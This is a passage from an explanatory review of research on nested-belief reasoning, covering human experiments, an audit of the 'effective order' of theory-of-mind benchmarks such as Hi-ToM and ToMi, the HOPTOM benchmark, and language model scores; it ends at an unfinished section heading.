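Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, set out to write questions that people could answer correctly only by working out the whole chain. They found that people could answer more than half of the questions O'Grady's team had used, and more than half of those from a 2017 study by Oesch and Dunbar, by working out only part of it.

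Their most extreme example is a nine-layer statement about a man called Frank and his shopping, and the correct answer is "false". A reader can shorten the statement in sixteen ways by starting at either end and stopping before the other. Fourteen of the shortened statements are also false, so people who give up after the first two or three layers will usually be credited with following all nine.

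Offering more answer choices does not solve this by itself. In another of the older stories, Gavin boasts about his qualifications while he and three other people wait for a job interview. The question has five layers and ends with what Sophie thinks. The right answer is that Gavin should be less condescending, but everyone else in the room would agree, so it hardly matters whose thoughts the reader works out.

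Wilson and his colleagues therefore wrote two new stories in which the characters' beliefs differ much more. In one, Peter leaves his drawing in a box in the garden and goes indoors. As a trick, his sister Mary hides it behind a bush while Mum, Dad and Gran watch. While Mary isn't looking, the wind blows it under the car. Mum goes to answer the door. Dad then tells Mary to take the drawing to the kitchen, and Gran goes with her, but on the way Gran suggests Mum's study instead. Mary meets Peter, and they leave the drawing on a shelf in the living room. After Mary leaves, Peter hides it in his bedroom.

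The question asks where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. The answer depends on how much of the chain the reader works out:

| Part of the chain | Answer |
|---|---|
| Gran thinks | In the study |
| Dad thinks Gran thinks | In the kitchen |
| Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | Under the car |
| Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | Behind the bush |
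| The whole chain, starting with Peter | In the little box |
| Peter thinks | In the bedroom |
| Peter thinks Mary thinks | In the living room |

Each further level of belief depends on a character who missed something. Dad didn't hear Gran suggest the study, Mum left while the drawing was still under the car, and Mary didn't see the wind take it. Peter saw none of this, so he should suppose that Mary thinks the adults still have the box in mind.

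The question is an imperfect test because a reader who starts with Peter and stops after three or four layers will get the same answer, the box. That answer is also debatable, since Peter meets Mary indoors with his drawing and could guess that the adults had watched her take it.

In the first study, 66 adults in the United Kingdom answered a fifth-order question about each of four stories, two older and two new. Each question had seven possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Participants could reread the story while answering. They got 80% right on the older stories and 17% on the new ones. Half were promised a $4 bonus for a perfect score, but the bonus made no significant difference.

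The participants had always done the older stories first, which might have tired them or taught them bad habits. To address this, Wilson and colleagues ran a second study in which 60 people saw only the new stories, with a few corrections. Those without special help got 15% right, again close to chance.

The other half stood to win £10 for a perfect score, and their instructions encouraged them to take their time and use pen and paper. After a simple practice story, they built up to each fifth-order question through questions about the last person in the chain, then the last two, and so on. Their accuracy on the fifth-order questions was higher, at 45%. They spent an average of about 17 minutes on the study, compared with less than 7 for the others, though they also had more questions to answer.

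The 45% is an average of two very different results. Of the 30 people who received help, 19 correctly answered the fifth-order question about Peter's drawing. Eight correctly answered the one about the other new story, which is not reliably better than chance. That story, about trainee chefs sabotaging one another over a prawn cocktail, is about 50% longer. This group had the offer of money, the encouragement and the step-by-step questions all at once, so the study can't show which of them helped.

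Even second-order questions about these stories tripped up some adults, although many children of five or six can pass simpler second-order tests. Wilson and his co-authors blame the number of characters and places. They give a formula for how many combinations of beliefs a situation allows, where *A* is the number of people, *L* the number of places and *R* the number of layers:

*AL* × (*AL* − *L*)^(*R* − 1)

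In a game of hide-and-seek with two players and two hiding places, there are 4 possibilities at the first level and 64 at the fifth. With the five people and seven places in Peter's story, there are 35 at the first level and more than 21 million at the fifth. The story rules out nearly all of these, so readers don't have to go through them one by one. They have to remember who was present at each move and apply this to one person after another. The researchers accept that requiring people to consider every combination would be too strict a standard.

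### Reading times and spy stories

Whalen, Zunshine and Holquist (2012), in *Theory of Mind and embedding of perspective*, measured how fast people read stories with nested mental states. They gave 16 readers 84 vignettes of about the same length, with zero to five layers of mental states. The text appeared a few words at a time, and readers could not go back. They read fastest with one layer and slowed down as the layers increased. With no mental states, they read about as slowly as with four layers.

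So mental states do not simply add to the work of reading. Whalen, Zunshine and Holquist (2015), in *Increases in Perspective Embedding Increase Reading Time Even with Typical Text Presentation*, suggest that the vignettes without mental states may have been less engaging or more densely packed with facts. One such vignette is a recipe with chickpeas, tomatoes and a long list of spices.

After each vignette in the 2012 study, readers answered a yes-or-no question. They got 84% right overall, and only the fifth level was harder than the rest. This looks like the limit that Kinderman's team had found with quite a different method. But the three scholars warn that they struggled to write short, clear questions about five layers, and that some of the answers were debatable. Some of the vignettes meant to have five layers may also have had fewer. *Validating judgments of perspective embedding*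 (Whalen, Zunshine and colleagues, 2016) reports the counting exercise mentioned earlier, which used the same vignettes. For one sentence meant to have five layers, the average count was 3.2, and the researchers came to think that it had three or four.

In the 2015 study, another 16 people read the same vignettes with the whole text on the screen for as long as they wanted, so they could reread it. They spent longer on the deepest vignettes than the earlier readers had, but were no more accurate. The researchers didn't track eye movements, so they don't know how much anyone reread. Nobody could look back at the text after seeing the question, when rereading would be most useful.

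Whether readers prefer more layers depends on the kind of story. Carney, Wlodarski and Dunbar (2014), in *Inference or Enaction?*, varied the number of layers in stories about relationships and in stories about espionage. More layers made people rate the relationship stories higher and the spy stories lower. The researchers think this is because relationships are familiar to us from human evolution and espionage is not. People were rating quality, so the experiment doesn't show that they understood the spy stories less well. But the result makes it harder to generalise from stories about friends and romance to stories about deception.

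### What the experiments measure

The 90% and the 17% can both be right. O'Grady's students had to know who was in on a secret, and people are good at that. Wilson's participants had to apply one character's ignorance to another's view of a third, and so on through five people, which few people can do without help. Wilson and his co-authors suggest that in daily life people often get by with part of the chain. They also suggest that good plot writers save their audience from holding the whole chain in mind at once, as van Duijn argues of *Othello*.

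Van Duijn's suspicion that people understand the story but are confused by the wording of the question is harder to test. The students in Edinburgh answered most of the spoken questions correctly, even the long ones, but they may not have needed to understand the whole sentence. Wilson's step-by-step questions simplified both the wording and the reasoning, so either could explain the improvement. A better test would be to describe the same five-layer situation in several short sentences and see whether people still made mistakes.

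These findings don't establish a single limit on how many layers people can follow. Most people can probably follow a story whose summary has five or more layers, but most probably can't reliably work out five layers of conflicting beliefs without help from the story. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than the percentages suggest, because it comes from only two stories.

### What a fair comparison with models would need

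The experiments differ so much in their conditions that a model could look superhuman beside one of them and ordinary beside another.

| Study | Access to the story | Chance of a lucky guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiller and Dunbar | Heard it read aloud | 1 in 2 | First failures peak around fourth order |
| O'Grady and colleagues | Could replay it, but only before the questions | 1 in 2 | About 90% correct, up to seventh order |
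| Whalen and colleagues, 2015 | Could reread it, but only before the question | 1 in 2 | Accuracy falls at fifth order |
| Wilson and colleagues, new stories | Could reread it while answering | 1 in 7 | 15–17% correct at fifth order, or 45% with help |

A language model usually has the whole story available while it answers, and many models write out pages of reasoning first. For a fair comparison, people should be able to reread the story after seeing the question, make notes and take as long as they like. Otherwise the test partly compares a person's memory with a model's access to the text. Testing people without notes would also provide a rough comparison for models that answer straight away. In Wilson's second study, a model that scored 40% would do far better than the people who had no help and slightly worse than those who had it.

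People and models should get the same practice examples, hints and answer choices. Researchers also need to decide how to handle carelessness. Wilson and his colleagues excluded 14 of the 74 people in their second study, mostly for failing attention checks or answering too fast. That makes sense for finding out what people can do, but it would give people an unfair advantage in a comparison that counted every careless mistake by a model.

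A good human baseline would need many stories, with answers that independent readers agree on. Each way of shortening the chain of beliefs should lead to a different answer. Stories about deception should also come with some plain questions, such as what Emma's boss will do next. Someone who gets these right but the nested questions wrong has probably followed the plot.

Practice can make people seem to reason through more steps than they do. In one well-known game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A perfectly logical player who expects everyone else to be perfectly logical will choose 0. In a single round, most people choose a number between 20 and 35, which takes about two steps of reasoning. Over repeated rounds, people's choices drift towards 0, because each time they only need to reason a step or two beyond the previous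 round.

Practice could help with Wilson's new stories in an even simpler way. In the first study, the answer to both fifth-order questions was the object's starting place (the little box for the drawing and the counter for the prawn cocktail). Few people seem to have noticed this after two stories, but somebody who had seen hundreds might learn to pick the starting place without thinking about Mum, Dad or Gran.

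## How many perspectives a question really requires

Wilson and his colleagues looked for shortcuts by shortening each question and checking whether the answer changed. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks at the events of the story instead.

In the opening example, Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all see where a cake is put, and each knows that the others saw. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is a fourth-order question, but anyone who knows where the cake went can answer it. A question's effective order is the number of distinct story events needed to settle its layers. All four layers here depend on the same event, so the effective order is one. A question has full effective order if every layer needs its own event.

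### The letter in the drawer

A short story about a lie shows how the count works:

1. Anna, Ben and Clara together see a letter in the drawer.
2. Anna secretly moves it to the safe.
3. Anna tells Ben alone that it is in the desk, and Ben believes her.

The question is "Where does Anna think Ben thinks Clara thinks it is?"

The method turns each event into a perspective record. Each record holds a value, here a possible location of the letter, and this value can be false. The record also lists who had access to the value, who knew about that access, and whose belief changed.

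| Event | Value | Who had access, and who knew | Whose own belief changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All three see the letter | Drawer | Anna, Ben and Clara, all aware of one another | Anna, Ben and Clara |
| 2. Anna moves it | Safe | Anna, and nobody else knows | Anna |
| 3. Anna lies to Ben | Desk | Anna and Ben, both aware of each other | Ben |

In event 3, Anna has access to the value "desk" because she says it, but only Ben's belief changes. A method that updated everyone present in the same way would represent Anna as believing her own lie.

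The next step is to split the question into prefixes, starting with the first name and adding one name at a time. A record supports the first prefix, "Anna thinks", if it changed Anna's own belief. It supports a longer prefix if Anna really had access to the value and, for each later person in the chain, either that person openly shared the access or the people before them saw or wrongly assumed that they had it. When several records support a prefix, the latest one determines the answer for that prefix, because a belief lasts until something changes it.

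| Prefix | Settled by | Answer | If Anna lies to Ben and Clara together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna thinks | Event 2 | Safe | Event 2, safe |
| Anna thinks Ben thinks | Event 3 | Desk | Event 3, desk |
| Anna thinks Ben thinks Clara thinks | Event 1 | Drawer | Event 3, desk |

If *s*₁ is the number of the event that settles the first prefix, *s*₂ the number for the second, and so on up to *s*ₖ for a question with *k* layers, then the effective order *r* is the number of different events in the list:

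*r* = |{*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ}|

For the original story, the list is 2, 3, 1, so the effective order is three. If Anna lies to Ben and Clara together, and both believe her, the list is 2, 3, 3. The wording of the question stays the same, but its effective order drops to two.

Each prefix requires a new search through the whole story. Someone who assumed that each added layer leads further back in time would look only at what came before event 2 and miss the lie.

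Reordering the names can also change a question's effective order. "Where does Clara think Ben thinks Anna thinks it is?" has an effective order of one, because event 1 is the only event Clara knows about. "Where does Ben think Anna thinks it is?" also has an effective order of one, even though Anna has deceived Ben. He believes what she told him, so he assumes that she believes it too.

A character can also hear something without others knowing, or be wrongly thought to have heard it. If Clara had listened from behind a curtain while Anna lied, she would know what Ben had come to believe, but he would not know that she knew. The records show that this awareness runs only one way, so the event can settle what Clara thinks Ben thinks but not what Ben thinks Clara thinks. If Ben had been wearing earphones and nodded without hearing Anna, the record would list him as someone she wrongly thinks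 heard her. Anna would then think that Ben thinks the letter is in the desk, but he would still think it was in the drawer.

### How layers collapse

You et al. find three patterns in which a question has more layers than events to settle them. In the pattern they call subsumed perspectives, a further character shares the event that already settled an earlier layer, as all four characters do with the cake. In an idle gap, the characters have seen different things, but the differences don't affect the answer. For instance, Clara might leave the room an hour before Ben, but nobody touches the letter in that hour. The third pattern is a reported mental state, where one statement settles several layers at once. Examples are Anna's lie to Ben and Clara together and a narrator's statement of what one character thinks another believes.

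They then audited three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for language models. Since computer programs had generated the stories, the researchers could build the records from the programs' own logs of who did what, without relying on the published answers. These are the results for the highest order in each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Questions audited | Layers in each question | Mean effective order | Full effective order |
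|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 3,298 | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 120 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

The figure for ToMi is less damning than it looks. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar et al., 2023) describes a typical ToMi story, in which one character moves an object from one container to another and a second character may or may not have left the room first. Some questions therefore ask about true beliefs and others about false ones. A test needs both, since a model could otherwise score well by always naming the old location. ToMi labels 1,448 of the 1,998 audited questions "no-ToM", so most of the shortfall is by design. The problem is treating a single score for all the second-order questions as a measure of second-order reasoning.

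The ExploreToM figure covers only questions about location, which make up about a third of the second-order questions in the released sample. Nearly all the collapsed questions (2,881 of 3,080) involve idle gaps. A careful reader still has to check that nothing relevant happened while the characters were apart, which takes some attention to who saw what. But a reader who ignored the characters would get the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the reader tracked what they saw.

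*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is the most interesting of the three for stories about deception. In its stories, five characters in a room move an object and leave one after another. In half the stories, some of them then make false claims about the object, either publicly or privately. A single event settles all four layers in 26 of the 120 fourth-order questions, and two events do in another 63. Only three of the questions have an effective order of four.

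All three questions come from the 45 whose stories include a claim. The mean effective order at the fourth level is 2.44 with claims and 1.84 without. This difference makes sense because characters in Hi-ToM's stories without claims can differ only in when they came and went. A lie can give one listener a belief that nobody else has, although a lie told to everyone at once has the opposite effect. But three questions are very few, and He and colleagues did not set out to vary effective order.

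Subsumed perspectives account for 54% of the collapsed layers in Hi-ToM, idle gaps for 33% and reported mental states for 13%. Adding names to a question does little to raise its effective order. From second-order to fourth-order questions, the average rises only from 1.40 to 2.07, and the share of questions with full effective order falls from 40.0% to 2.5%.

The audit also found that Hi-ToM's answer key is inconsistent. The benchmark includes every question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once without, and the answer should be the same both times. For 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions, the two copies have different answers marked as correct. A model that answered every question correctly would still lose a mark on each of those pairs.

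ToMi has problems with its answers too. Records built from its logs lead to the published answer for all 550 questions labelled "ToM", but for only 68.0% of the others. One likely reason, described by Sclar and colleagues, is that readers can't always tell who saw what. In one of their examples, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and then Oliver, still in the front yard, moves an object out of a basket. ToMi's answer is that Ethan thinks the object is in the basket. In a small human study, 80% of answers agreed when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but only 20% did when he moved an apple to a pantry, which is probably in or near the kitchen, where Ethan is.

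MoToMQA was harder to audit because people wrote its seven stories by hand and there are no logs. Its 70 true-or-false statements about mental states cover desires, intentions and emotions as well as beliefs. You et al. used a language model to mark which event settles each layer, so these results are less certain than the others.

MoToMQA's published levels run from two to six, but they count the person answering and every mental-state verb, even verbs joined by "and" rather than nested. In this report's terms, the statements at levels five and six are third or fourth order, and the mean effective orders for those two levels are 1.50 and 2.00. No statement above the third published level has full effective order, and none has an effective order above three. In 10 of the 21 true statements of third or higher order, the story states the nested thought outright, so a respondent only has to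 find the right sentence.

### When different layers have the same answer

A question can have full effective order and still be easy to answer correctly by luck. In the letter question, Anna thinks that Ben thinks that Clara thinks the letter is in the drawer, and Clara does think it is there. Somebody who lost track of Anna and Ben and answered only for Clara would be right.

You and colleagues therefore check separately whether the correct answer matches the answer to a simpler question. In Hi-ToM, the correct answer matches either the answer to a shorter prefix or the object's real final location for 66.7% of second-order questions and 85.0% of fourth-order ones. A respondent wouldn't necessarily know which shortened version to use, so a simple trick would not score 85.0%. But because of this overlap, a correct fourth-order answer is rarely good evidence of fourth-order reasoning.

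The researchers use a stricter test for their own models' answers, one that would catch the letter question. It also compares the correct answer with what the first and last characters in the chain themselves believe.

One more event makes the answer to the letter question harder to guess. Suppose Clara later finds the letter in the safe and puts it in her bag, while Ben watches through the window unnoticed. Clara and Ben now both think the letter is in her bag, and Ben knows that Clara thinks so. Anna has missed all this, so the correct answer is still "the drawer". A reader who answers for Clara alone, or for what Ben thinks Clara thinks, will now say "the bag" and be wrong. But a reader can still skip Ben and get the right answer by working out where Anna thinks Clara thinks the letter is.

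Wilson's question about Peter's drawing shows how the two approaches differ. Peter's own belief depends on hiding the drawing in his bedroom, and what he thinks Mary thinks depends on leaving it with her in the living room. Everything he thinks she thinks about the adults depends on the box in the garden. Under the rule for perspective records, this fifth-order question has an effective order of only three, yet few people could answer Wilson's fifth-order questions without help.

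Effective order doesn't measure difficulty, partly because the rule counts only from the outside in. The inner parts of the chain, such as where Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is, have different answers of their own and can easily mislead a reader. You et al. accept that full effective order doesn't rule out matching answers or establish the least reasoning a respondent needs.

The researchers used the idea to build a new benchmark, HOPTOM, by deciding who would know what before writing each story. All its main questions, from first to fifth order, have full effective order. Each further layer must also depend on an earlier event than the layer before it, a stricter rule that the letter question would fail. This rule creates a clue, because the answer to the deepest questions tends to be one of the first places the story mentions. The researchers varied the positions of the events and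 mixed in other updates to make the pattern less regular, but they acknowledge that a model could still benefit from naming an early location.

### The logic of who knows what

Logicians studied nested beliefs for decades before anyone tested language models on them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* dates epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, to the 1960s and dynamic epistemic logic, which deals with changes in knowledge, to the late 1980s.

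The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) explains that a public announcement of a simple fact makes it common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A question about such a fact could have any number of layers, and the announcement alone would be enough to answer it. But the basic version of this logic assumes that announcements are true and that everyone trusts them completely, so it cannot represent Anna's lie.

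Bolander (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, works through a false-belief task in a version of the logic that allows false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The logic represents belief by arrows between possible worlds. An arrow labelled with a character's name points to a world that the character thinks might be the real one. At first there is one world, with the marble in the basket, and Sally's and Anne's arrows both loop back to it.

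Bolander represents Anne's move as two possible events. In the real one, the marble goes into the box, and in the other, nothing happens. Arrows show which event each character believes took place. From the real event, Anne's arrow points back to the same event, while Sally's points to "nothing happens". Combining the events with the original world gives two new worlds, a real one with the marble in the box and an imagined one with it in the basket. From the real world, Anne's arrow points back to the same world, and Sally's points to the imagined one.

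To answer a nested question, the reader follows the arrows in order. For "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?", Anne's arrow stays in the real world and Sally's then leads to the imagined one, where the marble is in the basket. For "Where does Sally think Anne thinks it is?", Sally's arrow leads to the imagined world and Anne's stays there, so the answer is again the basket. The procedure works for any depth of nesting, which was one of Bolander's aims. Effective order adds the number of separate events the answer depends on, which the arrows don't show.

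Bolander found a mistake in this first version. The description of Anne's move has Sally's ignorance built into it, so the logic implies that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket even if she never leaves the room. He fixed this by making her arrow depend on whether she is present.

Other researchers have used similar ideas in computer programs. Sclar and colleagues built a tracker that keeps a separate picture of the world for each chain of characters, such as one for what Bob thinks Alice believes. It updates a picture only if every character in the chain witnessed the event. The tracker is designed to work at any depth, although the number of pictures grows exponentially with depth. Sclar and colleagues tested it only up to second order because the benchmarks of the time went no further. Shirvani, Ware and Farrell used possible worlds to represent characters' beliefs in a program that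 plans stories, and found that the results matched what a human audience expected.

### The fox's breakfast

These systems do little to explain why Anna lied. Bertram Bruce and Denis Newman's 1978 article "Interacting Plans" starts instead from what the characters are trying to do. Many fairy tales depend on one character knowing another's plan. In *Hansel and Gretel* (2025), the hungry children lie awake and hear their stepmother persuade their father to abandon them in the woods. Hansel can prepare because the parents don't know that he knows their plan.

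In *Analysis of Interacting Plans*, Bruce (1979) applies the method to a children's story. A fox who plans to eat a rooster invites him down from a tree to have breakfast at the fox's house. The rooster accepts on condition that his friend can come too, and says the friend is asleep in the hollow trunk. The fox expects a second rooster and puts his head in, but the friend is a dog, who bites him on the nose.

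Bruce calls the breakfast a virtual plan, meaning one that a character wants another to believe in but does not intend to carry out. It works for the fox because the rooster has to leave the tree in both the pretended plan and the real one. The rooster knows what the fox is planning but pretends to be fooled, which Bruce calls double deception. He also knows that the fox thinks he doesn't know, and he relies on this when he suggests bringing a friend.

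Some readers, especially young children, instead thought the rooster was a fool who survived by luck. One ten-year-old explained, "Roosters are dumb animals! They have pointed heads." According to Bruce, the two readings depend on a single belief, namely whether the rooster knows that foxes like to eat roosters and uses this in his plan. If he doesn't, he has no hidden plan and believes he and the fox are only arranging breakfast.

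So the number of perspectives in a story can depend on what the reader thinks a character intends. The method of You and colleagues can represent either interpretation of the rooster, but someone has to choose one first. Bruce's diagrams become unclear with more than two characters and need redrawing whenever a belief changes. Perspective records handle additional characters and changing beliefs easily, but they don't include goals or plans.

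You and colleagues state that their method covers definite beliefs about one specified thing at a time, such as where the letter is. It leaves out uncertainty, degrees of trust and beliefs that characters infer from indirect clues. In the letter story, Ben either believes Anna or he doesn't. The method can't represent him thinking that she is probably lying but searching the desk anyway and watching her face as he searches.

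Hi-ToM avoids the problem by using fixed rules for trust. A listener believes a speaker who left the room later than the listener did, and the speaker always assumes that everyone believed the claim. In one story, Aiden leaves before Isabella and then announces publicly that a pear is in the blue drawer. Isabella moved the pear after he left, so she doesn't believe him, but the three characters who left before him do. Nobody considers why Aiden might want to mislead them, and Aiden never suspects that Isabella doesn't believe him. These rules give every question a definite answer, but they remove most of the judgement that people need to handle a lie in real life.

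In a double bluff, much of the reasoning can happen before any beliefs are recorded. Suppose Ben never believes Anna, so she tells him truthfully that the letter is in the safe, and he searches the desk. The record has to contain Ben's new belief, that the letter is in the desk, which is not what Anna said. Whoever writes it must already have worked out that Ben distrusts Anna and that she is counting on it. Even for the plain lie, someone has to decide whether Ben believes Anna before the method can start, and Ben faces the same decision in the story.

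## How well models follow nested beliefs

Hi-ToM has fixed rules for trust, so a model doesn't have to judge whether a character will believe a liar. The four 2023 models that He and colleagues tested still did badly. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4, chose the right answer 58% of the time, or 60% when it also explained its reasoning. These averages include easy questions about where the object really is. Under a stricter score, an answer counted only if the model had also answered every lower-order question about the same story correctly. By that score, GPT-4 fell from nearly perfect on questions about the object's real location to nearly zero on fourth-order questions.

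GPT-4 scored 56% on stories with deceptive messages and 60% on stories without them. Reasoning step by step raised its score on the stories without deception to 64% but did not change its score on those with deception. He et al. suspect that once a false claim misleads the model at one step, the mistake causes errors in later steps. But the stories with deception also require the model to apply the rules for trust, so the lower score may not be due to the lies themselves.

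Hi-ToM's inconsistent answer key accounts for some of the lost marks, but not for most of GPT-4's errors. You et al. found conflicting answers for 138 of its 600 questions, so a perfect model could average at most 88.5%.

### Small changes to familiar stories

Models had done better on simpler stories. Michal Kosinski gave eleven models two kinds of false-belief task used with children. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025).

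Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took stories from an early version of Kosinski's study and changed small details. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe the label, and GPT-3.5 completed the story correctly. Ullman then wrote four versions in which she has no reason to believe it, and the model still expected her to:

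| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. When Ullman changed the story so that both men left and came back, the model predicted that Mark would also think the cat was in the basket, although Mark had moved it himself.

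The answers also depended on details that should not matter. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 leaned towards "popcorn" when the last line was about what Sam loves eating rather than what she believes. An accidental double space between two sentences switched that answer back to "chocolate".

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a good average. If a machine gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. This is a good argument against crediting a model with a general ability, but it is less useful for estimating how often the model will be wrong on ordinary stories. By the same standard, many of the adults in Wilson's experiments would fail too.

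Newer models handle most of these changes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories following Ullman's principles, because the originals might be in the models' training data. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which reason at length before answering. The models got most of the stories right, and Claude did worse when its reasoning was switched off.

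Nearly all the models still failed two variations of the moved-object story. In one, the containers are transparent. In the other, the object sits on top of them. For example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and when he comes back he should see that it is now on a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and answered that he would go to the chest. de Haan and colleagues think models fail here because they cannot picture the scene. But Claude's explanation fits Ullman's suspicion at least as well, because Claude recognised a familiar puzzle and gave the usual answer.

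### Matching adults on true-or-false statements

The strongest claim that models match people comes from *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2024). The researchers wrote the MoToMQA stories and statements, based on the test that Kinderman's team gave to students. They asked five models and 29,259 people in the United Kingdom to judge whether the statements were true or false. For the models, they compared the probabilities that each one gave to the words "true" and "false", without having it write out any reasoning.

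| Published level | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 82% |

These levels count the respondent. The top one contains statements of third or fourth order.

The column for people shows the accuracy of a majority vote, so "adult human performance" here does not mean how well a typical person did. Each participant judged one statement, and Street and colleagues scored the majority's answer to each statement. If 60% of the people judging each statement were right, this method would give people 100%. It is a reasonable way to compare a crowd with a model that gives one answer per statement.

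GPT-4's lead at the top level is also not statistically significant by the researchers' own test, while people's lead at level 5 is. Each percentage comes from 14 statements, each presented in four slightly different ways, so at the top level GPT-4 was right 52 times out of 56 and the majority of people 46 times. Neither column falls steadily as the levels rise. Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different mental process for more deeply nested statements, but with so few statements per level, one or two confusing ones could produce the same pattern.

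De Haan and colleagues gave their models a similar test, using older stories like those Kinderman's team wrote. Claude answered every question correctly with reasoning on and 92% with it off. True-or-false tests like these are now too easy to show differences between the strongest models.

### HOPTOM

HOPTOM, an October 2026 benchmark by You and colleagues, is designed to be harder to pass by shortcuts. The researchers began with ten plots in which characters leave and come back, watch in secret, lie, misinterpret what they see or unknowingly pass on false information. They made ten versions of each plot with different names, settings and objects, and wrote each version as both prose and dialogue, for a total of 200 texts.

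Each text has five main questions, one at each order from first to fifth, all with full effective order, and four control questions, from second to fifth order. Most of the controls have some layers that collapse, and the rest happen to have the same answer as a simpler question. A respondent who relies on lower-order shortcuts should therefore do better on the controls than on the main questions.

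Models had to produce an answer rather than choose one from a list. These are their scores on the main questions when they answered directly, without extended thinking:

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
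| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Average | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

Each score covers 200 questions drawn from only ten plots, so one odd plot affects 20 questions. Two of the models score slightly higher at fifth order, possibly because of the clue described earlier, that the answer to the deepest questions tends to be one of the first places in the story. The scores come from tests that You and colleagues ran in September 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

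GPT-6 Sol did better on the fourth-order controls than on the main questions, as expected if it sometimes takes shortcuts. The other three models did badly on both. The effect of shortcuts is clearer in two smaller models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Some of HOPTOM's main questions still have the same answer as a simpler question. From second order up, Gemma got 64% of these right and Qwen3 got 56%. Both scored 10% on main questions that don't share an answer with a simpler question.

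When given seven answer choices, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 34.0% to 92.4% on the 900 questions about the prose stories, including 89.2% on the main questions. GPT-6 Sol rose only from 55.4% to 58.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got worse. You et al. point out that choices can provide cues and let a model eliminate wrong answers. That doesn't explain very well why one model gained so much, since all four saw the same choices, which could include the real location and the answers to shallower questions. Perhaps Claude approached the two formats differently, for instance by working through the story in only one of them. Whatever the cause, its 16.0% at fourth order should not be taken as the limit of its ability.

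### How both results can be right

"Adult human performance" and "20% at fourth order" describe very different tests:

| | MoToMQA, top level | HOPTOM, fourth order |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Third or fourth | Fourth |
| Mean effective order | 2 | 4 |
| Answer format | True or false | Open |
| Score from guessing | 50% | Much lower |
| Who scored what | GPT-4 93%, majority of adults 82% | Average of four newer models 20.0% |

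Guessing accounts for part of the difference. A model that could answer 86% of the true-or-false statements and guessed at random on the rest would score 93% on average. Effective order accounts for some of it too, but probably not all. The four newer models averaged only 44.6% on HOPTOM's second-order questions, even though those questions have an effective order of two, the same as the average at MoToMQA's top level.

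The kind of story probably matters as well. MoToMQA's stories are about affairs, rivalries at work and worried parents, so a reader can often judge a statement from what people in such situations usually feel. Some of these stories also state the nested thought outright. In HOPTOM, a reader has to keep track of what Clara saw and heard to work out which drawer she thinks a letter is in, because general knowledge of how people behave doesn't help.

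GPT-4 judged statements about short social stories roughly as well as a majority of adults, but much newer models failed to track conflicting beliefs when they had to answer immediately. Comparing the models with people on HOPTOM would require giving people the same questions under similar conditions.

### Twenty people without the text

In an initial test with human participants, You et al. recruited 20 people through a Chinese online survey panel and gave them three of the stories, with nine questions each. Participants correctly answered the main fourth-order questions 4 times out of 60 (6.7%) and the fourth-order controls 41.7% of the time.

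Participants could not look back at a story while answering, whereas the models had the whole text available. The models' score of 20.0%, three times the human score, therefore doesn't show that they are three times as good as people. People answered only 58.3% of the first-order questions correctly. Many of those mistakes probably came from forgetting who had been where, since anyone who follows Maxi's story can work out a single character's belief.

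Three stories are also too few. Participants did much worse on the main questions at second order (31.7%) than at third (58.3%), which suggests that a particular question was confusing. The pilot does support the researchers' claim that people, like models, do better when a question allows a shortcut. But it can't show how well people would do with the text in front of them. HOPTOM might be hard even then, just as Wilson's fifth-order questions were hard for people who could reread.

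### Whether thinking longer helps

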